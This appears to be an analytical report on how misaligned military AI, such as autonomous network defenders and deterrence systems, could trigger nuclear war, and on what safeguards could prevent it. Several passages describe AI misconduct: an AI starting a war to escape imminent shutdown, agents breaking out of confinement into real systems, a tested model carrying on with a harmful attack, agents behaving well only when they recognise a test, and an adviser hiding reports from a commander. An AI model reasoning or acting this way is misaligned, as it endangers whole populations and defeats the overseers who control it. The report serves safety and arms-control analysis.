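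Newer work examines damage to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Hot soot in the stratosphere destroys ozone, so the sunlight that returns as the soot clears would be more harmful. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports simulations in which a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot destroys about 75% of the world's ozone when the loss is greatest. For 5 million tonnes, the estimates range from 20% to about 40%. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026) found that a small war in the tropics could destroy more ozone than a large one elsewhere.

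### What a cyber attack could do by itself

There appears to be no comparable model of how many people would die if an AI agent shut down power, water and communications around the world. Researchers have estimated the cost of past cyberattacks such as NotPetya, but those attacks were far smaller. The best-known attack on a power grid, in Ukraine in December 2015, left about 230,000 people without electricity for a few hours.

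A much longer failure could be deadly, because pumps need electricity to supply water and cities hold only a few days' food. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the astronomer Martin Rees, who warns that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies failed. In NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that food, water, energy and finance are so closely linked that even a limited nuclear exchange could make them fail far from any explosion. Some of those links would fail in the same way if something other than a nuclear weapon cut the power.

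The claim that such an attack could cause an existential catastrophe is conjecture. An agent would have to disable these services in most countries at once, keep them down for months, and defeat every attempt to run them by hand. Even then, the attack would not ruin the soil, block sunlight or destroy most machinery, so survivors could recover much more easily than after a nuclear winter. A cyber attack is more likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe by starting a nuclear war or slowing the recovery from one.

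### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, and set aside whether it would want to.

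Nuclear war seemed insufficient to Vermeer's team to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all the world's warheads, people are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. The team found the other two routes to extinction more plausible. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, and a few hundred million tonnes of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

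Toon uses the same asteroid to argue the opposite, since the darkness and cold after it struck killed about 75% of known species. But he also calls that shock more extreme than a nuclear war would be, so the comparison supports Vermeer's view slightly more than his own. People can also fish, store food and move to warmer places. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

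According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would still have to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed

The network defender and the deterrence system would fail this test. Neither aims at extinction, and neither could run for long without its operators and power supply. Vermeer adds that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is good evidence that these two failures wouldn't kill everyone, but it is only weak evidence about whether they could cause an unrecoverable collapse, because the team deliberately studied only extinction.

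### Losing control without a decisive weapon

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaigning organisation, replied that an AI would not need to kill everyone to cause an existential catastrophe. Conquerors seldom kill the whole population. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. The Observatory also objected that RAND considered only three weapons, when a much more intelligent system might find others.

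This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from RAND's study that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe, but it applies less well to the failures that concern armed forces today. The Dutch surrendered to a state that had an army, made demands and could govern them afterwards. An AI network defender that disables a rival's computers has no army, makes no demands and can't govern anyone, and a deterrence system that fires its missiles has nothing left to threaten with. The occupation also lasted only five years, because other countries defeated Germany, whereas an AI's control would be permanent only if no one could end it.

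The aftermath of a war may connect the two arguments. A government that had lost its capital and most of its officials might give whatever AI still worked control of its remaining food supply and police. If that AI was misaligned, people might be unable to take control back. Nobody has studied how likely this is.

### Whether a misaligned AI would want nuclear war

An AI that wanted power would have good reasons to avoid a nuclear war. It would run on chips in large data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People still build and repair nearly all of this infrastructure, and a major war would destroy much of it and kill many of them. Such an AI would do better to keep the peace at least until it could manage without humans, the last of Vermeer's four requirements. It might also try to prevent a war that humans were about to start.

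The danger of nuclear war may therefore come more from systems such as the network defender and the deterrence system, which don't take into account the destruction a war would cause, including their own. They would start a war even though they gain nothing from it.

Several things would weaken this argument. If robots could run power stations and chip factories, an AI would lose less by killing the people who run them now. It might also prefer a limited war, fought far from its own data centres, that weakened the governments most able to stop it. It could also threaten nuclear war without wanting one, as states do, and misjudge the response.

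An AI might also start a war if its chances of success were otherwise very low. Suppose it expects its operators to shut it down within a day, and estimates that it has a 1% chance of reaching its goal if nothing changes. If it believes that the chaos of a war would raise that chance to 3%, starting one serves its goal better, even if it loses most of its hardware. An AI with a short-term goal, such as winning a battle by Friday, may have no reason to preserve the data centres after that.

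Power-seeking systems are also hard to separate from narrow ones, because militaries increasingly build on general-purpose models. Such a model can accurately predict the effects of a nuclear war and still give them no weight in its decisions. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 went ahead with its attack even though, when asked, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person.

### From delegation to an existential outcome

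For a misaligned military system to cause an existential catastrophe through nuclear war, all of the following would have to happen:

1. A state gives an AI authority to act, or comes to rely on its advice.
2. The AI has an objective that favours attack in some situations.
3. A crisis or a false alarm creates such a situation.
4. No person or safeguard stops the AI in time.
5. The rival responds with force, and the conflict becomes nuclear.
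6. The exchange grows large and burns many cities.
7. Famine and the failure of basic services cause societies to collapse.
8. The survivors never recover.

There is less evidence for the later steps in this argument than for the earlier ones. States are already delegating tasks to AI, and AI agents in tests have pursued their tasks in ways that harm third parties. But two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, and there has never been a worldwide collapse.

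RAND researchers who studied how AI could cause a major war expect the sequence to stop before the fifth step. They argue that leaders usually manage crises, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that human oversight and other safeguards limit the risk further. History supports all three claims. But leaders can manage a crisis only if they know what is happening and have time to act, and either of the failures examined here could prevent that.

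Multiplying together a probability for each of the eight steps would give an answer that depends almost entirely on guesses. Guessing 10% for each step gives one in 100 million, while guessing 50% gives one in 256, which is nearly 400,000 times higher. No data could show which set of guesses is better.

Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps also underestimates the risk when the steps tend to happen together. Suppose there is a severe crisis in one year out of ten. In a crisis year, each of four steps has a 50% chance, and in any other year each has a 1% chance. Averaged over all years, each step has a 5.9% chance, and multiplying the four averages gives about one in 83,000 per year. The actual chance of all four happening in a given year is about one in 160, roughly 500 times higher, because they all become likely in the same years. A crisis could have this effect if it led a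 state to delegate more to its AI, the AI to report more threats, and the state's rival to respond more harshly.

The error can also go the other way. A near miss at the fourth step might frighten a government into taking authority back, which would make the later steps less likely. In principle, one could correct for this by estimating the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. But that requires estimating, for example, how often a nuclear exchange grows large after an AI has started it, and there are no past cases to draw on.

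The number of steps is arbitrary as well. An optimist could split the fourth step into five separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, and the outcome would look 16 times less likely than if the whole step had a 50% chance. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to existential catastrophe, such as a war that humanity survives but that makes a later loss of control more likely.

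Published estimates of existential risk don't solve these problems. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and attributes most of it to misaligned AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins regard his figures as partly guesswork, because they depend on so much that is unknown. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Neither Ord's estimate nor the survey isolates the risk from military AI, so neither can supply the missing numbers in the chain.

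## What could prevent these failures, and where each safeguard falls short

Stopping any one of the eight steps from delegation to collapse would prevent the catastrophe, so an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. Governments have focused most of their public effort on the first step, where a state hands authority to an AI, and mainly on one decision, the order to launch nuclear weapons.

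### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy that covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Both wordings appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025).

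If a misaligned AI tells a president that an attack is 99% certain, it has informed the decision but not made it, so the Chinese and American statement doesn't apply. The French and British policy would require a person to be involved, though perhaps only to pass the assessment on.

Five to seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such pledges, depending on how explicit a statement has to be to count, and the resolution names only four. All of these pledges are political statements that a government could abandon without breaking a treaty.

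On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that such resolutions are not legally binding and that every nuclear weapons state opposed this one or abstained.

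Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia both voted against the resolution in committee. They also opposed a wider resolution on military AI. The United States had backed a similar one in 2024, but this time it objected that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

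Resolution 80/23 lists technical dangers including malfunctions, intrusions, biases and hallucinations. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it leaves out the danger of a system that works properly but pursues the wrong objective.

States without nuclear weapons have gone further. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control, mentioning early warning as well as command, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

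Separate talks deal with autonomous weapons, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports wide support for action (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In November 2026, UN talks ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). After opposition from the United States and Russia, the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Those talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so they seem unlikely to produce rules for software that disables a computer.

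American rules have a similar gap. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions", but this statement of policy carries no penalty. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or request instructions. That second requirement would be a good rule for an AI defending a network, but the directive exempts cyber capabilities.

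| Text | What it covers | Does it reach AI that analyses warnings or gives advice? | Does it reach an AI network defender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| French and British policy | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Yes, if the analysis counts as critical | No |
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | Steps essential to advising the president or carrying out the decision | Yes, if the analysis counts as essential | No |
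| US defence act for 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out an order | Barely | No |
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | No | No |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Yes, but without defining control | Only inside those systems |

### Why a promise about launch doesn't reach far enough

AI already does some of the work that comes before a launch decision. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission because they help it analyse and interpret large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the remark and warns that speed could erode oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. Strategic Command also does conventional and planning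 work, so the remark does not show that AI assesses missile warnings.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) asks what human control means if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or have too little time to decide without them. Current promises of human control don't define it for these situations.

Cyber operations could start a nuclear war even if governments keep their promises to leave launch decisions to people. Suppose an AI defending one country's network disables a rival's ground station. The rival's leaders mistake this for the start of a disarming strike and order a launch, and the first country's leaders order a launch in return.

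Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to account. He also worries about autonomous weapons that attack sites connected with nuclear forces, and writes that India carried out such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan, though India has denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site there. A pledge to keep a human in the loop for a state's own nuclear launches would not restrict attacks on another state's nuclear forces.

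### Limits built into the system

Armed forces publish very little about how they restrict their AI agents, so the limits below are design principles, some of which may already be in use.

The simplest protection against an agent that strikes first is to confine it to its own network, using equipment it can't reconfigure. But somebody has to test that the confinement works. In some exercises, a configuration error left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

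A military that wants to defend forward could let a commander open a route to one named network for one operation. This compromise would suit a planned intrusion like the NSA's into five Chinese machines, but it gives up some of the speed that makes an agent attractive.

Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak can block a recognisable action, such as a command sent to a missile launcher, but it can't block everything that might lead to escalation, because that would require predicting how the rival would react, which is the judgement the AI agent may get wrong.

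#### Authority that runs out

Designers could make an agent's authority expire unless a person renews it, for instance by requiring a new digital key every four hours for any action outside the home network. An agent that lost contact would then stop acting outside that network when its key expired, unlike a dead-hand system, which attacks if it loses contact. An enemy might block the renewals to disarm the agent, so expiry should still leave it able to patch and isolate machines on the home network.

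Requiring supervisors to renew an agent's authorisation does little about copies on stolen computers, which can act without their owner's equipment. Supervisors can also start renewing out of habit. If renewal is due every four hours, they will approve a well-behaved agent about 2,190 times a year without finding anything wrong.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists, proposes that a tool introduced for support work should need a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before it takes on riskier decisions. This would interrupt the small, sensible steps through which software usually gains authority. However, the safeguard depends on somebody noticing that the tool's role has changed, which is easy when engineers connect it to a weapon but harder when officers start to rely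 on its summaries.

#### Objectives that count escalation

Including the harm of war in an agent's objective works only if the agent doesn't underestimate the chance of war. The network defender that waited for years and then attacked in a crisis still put that chance at 1 in 1,000. Designers could make it use the highest chance consistent with the evidence instead of its best guess. After 300 attacks without a war, that highest chance is about 1%. Using 1% raises the expected harm from the defender's strike from 12 to 102. The strike would avert only 24, so the defender waits.

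Applying the same caution to the enemy makes the agent attack. If it also assumes a 50% chance that the rival's attack would lead to war, its own strike seems to avert a loss of 1,224. Designers therefore have to make the agent pessimistic about the effects of its own strikes without making it equally pessimistic about the enemy's. This amounts to a political decision in favour of waiting, and engineers shouldn't make it.

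Leaders could make the corresponding decision for a deterrence system by stating how high its estimated probability of an attack must be before it recommends a launch. If they choose 99.9%, engineers have to set the loss from a mistaken launch (C) at 999 times the loss that a justified launch averts (B). The faulty system that launched at 0.5% would be easy to spot, because anyone could ask for its threshold. But a sound threshold can't correct an inflated estimate. A system trained on data that was half attacks put the chance of an attack at 99.99% when it was 1%, and that estimate would exceed even the 99.9% threshold.

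#### Testing for rare crises

Suppose an agent strikes first in 1% of severe crises. Testers would need about 300 simulated crises to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If they sampled ordinary days instead, and one day in 1,000 brought a severe crisis, they would need about 300,000 days. Tests should therefore contain a far higher share of crises than real life does, including false alarms, lost communications and tasks the agent can't complete within its limits.

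The specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They wanted each nuclear application of AI tested separately, with the people who would operate the system taking part. Such testing takes time, which fits badly with the Pentagon's requirement to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Testers also can't include a crisis nobody has imagined, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in a war.

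### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check for ways that a state's nuclear weapons and the systems around them could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews periodically and examine AI as part of them.

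The organisation says AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Misalignment adds a difficulty because a deterrence system may behave as designed even though its specification sets the wrong penalty for a mistaken launch, and reviewers who only compare the system with its specification will approve it. Reviewers would also have to ask whether the country's leaders would accept the specification if they understood it.

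Reviewers would need to understand both AI and nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. After taking a group of nuclear policy specialists to meet AI developers, Murphy (2026) also stressed the need for shared knowledge in *Two Black Boxes*. Training can narrow this gap fairly cheaply.

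A government can ignore the findings of even a good review, and a review every few years would miss most software updates. A review also covers only one side's systems, while an exchange between two automated systems can escalate even if each looks stable on its own.

### Measures that buy time

An AI system with a bad objective does less harm if people can stop it before it acts. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion argued that delaying a response to nuclear escalation can itself calm a crisis, because it leaves time for diplomacy.

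Ending launch on warning would give leaders far more time than using AI to analyse warnings faster. Kimball wants the major powers to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. If a state waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, a false alarm alone can't start a war, however low its software sets the threshold for an alarm. Storing warheads apart from missiles would make this policy harder to reverse in a panic, because crews would need hours or days to prepare a launch.

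But a state that slows down may fear losing its weapons before it can use them. Suppose it has 40 mobile missiles, and each has an independent 20% chance of surviving a first strike. The chance of losing all of them is about 0.013%, so the state has little need to rush. If better surveillance cuts each missile's chance of survival to 5%, the chance of losing all of them rises to about 13%. The danger would be even greater if AI learned how crews hide their missiles, because one discovery could expose many at once.

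This objection is strong for a state with a small, exposed arsenal. It is much weaker for the United States, whose submarines could retaliate later, although the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI might eventually help an attacker find weapons now hidden. So a state that wants its rival to wait has to protect its own ability to retaliate and also avoid threatening its rival's.

States could also agree on pauses between automated responses. For example, a ship's system could defend the ship once but would need an officer's approval to fire again within ten minutes. In the reaction model, the 26th response would then come after more than four hours instead of 26 seconds. Missile defences would need an exemption, because a second missile may arrive moments after the first. A state that adopted the rule alone would give its opponent ten minutes to attack freely, so few states would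 do so without an agreement.

A hotline can't interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could help immediately afterwards, when each government has to decide whether the other meant to attack. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Murphy works, is developing CATALINK, a crisis communications system intended to keep working when other links fail. A hotline also depends on the other side answering, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Whoever answers needs to know what their own country's AI has done, and secrecy often prevents that.

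### Limiting the damage

If an agent escapes anyway, defenders have to contain it. Dubber and Lazar begin with counter-proliferation. They want states to avoid leaks of cyber weapons and to keep capable agents away from proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them. They also want researchers to weigh the risks before publishing the weights or training code of dangerous systems. NotPetya used a tool that had leaked from the NSA, so this advice has a solid basis. But it would not help if a state lost control of its own agent.

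Proposed containment measures include AI that looks for unusual behaviour in power and water systems, decoy machines that lure copies of an agent into places where defenders can study them, and corrupted data that makes the agent behave erratically. Feeding it corrupted data is reasonable on a defender's own network, but to reach copies on foreign computers, defenders would have to break in, and the owners might see that as another attack. AI that can disable hostile software by itself is also a network defender, so it needs the same limits as the first network defender.

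The proposals for infrastructure look the most dependable, because they don't require anyone to outwit the agent. Operators would divide their networks so that an intruder in a water plant couldn't reach the power grid, keep manual controls, and store essential records and recovery instructions offline. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that security specialists have recommended most of this for years, but that operators often haven't done it because of the cost or because they trusted their existing defences too much.

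These measures could keep cities supplied through a cyber attack and help survivors recover from a war, but they would do little against a nuclear winter. Separating the networks that serve nuclear forces from those that serve conventional ones would help more with the nuclear route, because a stray copy would be less likely to reach a nuclear network and cause alarm. That separation is expensive and hard to do completely.

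### What one state could check about another's software

Inspectors can verify some promises about nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has defined how much of each is significant. In an essay published with the Federation of American Scientists' summary, Ankit Panda points out that AI has no comparable quantity. Computing power is the nearest equivalent, but a system's danger also depends on its data, training and design.

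If a state let its rival's experts inspect a deterrence system, they couldn't be sure that the program they saw was the one in the command bunker, or that nobody would change it after they left. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, would let them check later whether that copy had changed, but it wouldn't reveal a second copy elsewhere.

Reading the software wouldn't settle the matter either, because a neural network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that its own makers can't fully interpret. METR had access to unpublished examples from Anthropic and still found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. A rival's inspectors would probably see less, and what they did see might help them fool the system in a war. Cyber agents would be even harder to inspect, because showing a rival how a cyber weapon breaks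 in destroys its value. This is a large part of Dubber and Lazar's case against relying on a ban. They also fear a ban would make defenders complacent.

States can check the equipment around the software more easily than the software itself. At the sites they visit, inspectors could confirm that no cable connects the computers that analyse warnings to the ones that transmit launch orders. They could also count warheads in storage, and states could use satellites to watch for crews moving them. In joint exercises, each navy could time the other's responses to check whether it kept to an agreed pause, although a ship might follow different rules in a war.

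The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human authority over launches into operational safeguards. Storage rules and agreed pauses would qualify as such safeguards because a rival can observe whether a state keeps them. Kimball would add independent audits and regular reports from each military on the AI tools it uses in nuclear operations.

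An adviser that leaves thirty-six reassuring reports out of a summary would escape nearly all of these checks, because its only output is text on a commander's screen. A rival would have to trust the owner's tests and reviews, and would have some reason to, since the owner would also suffer from a war that its adviser started by mistake.
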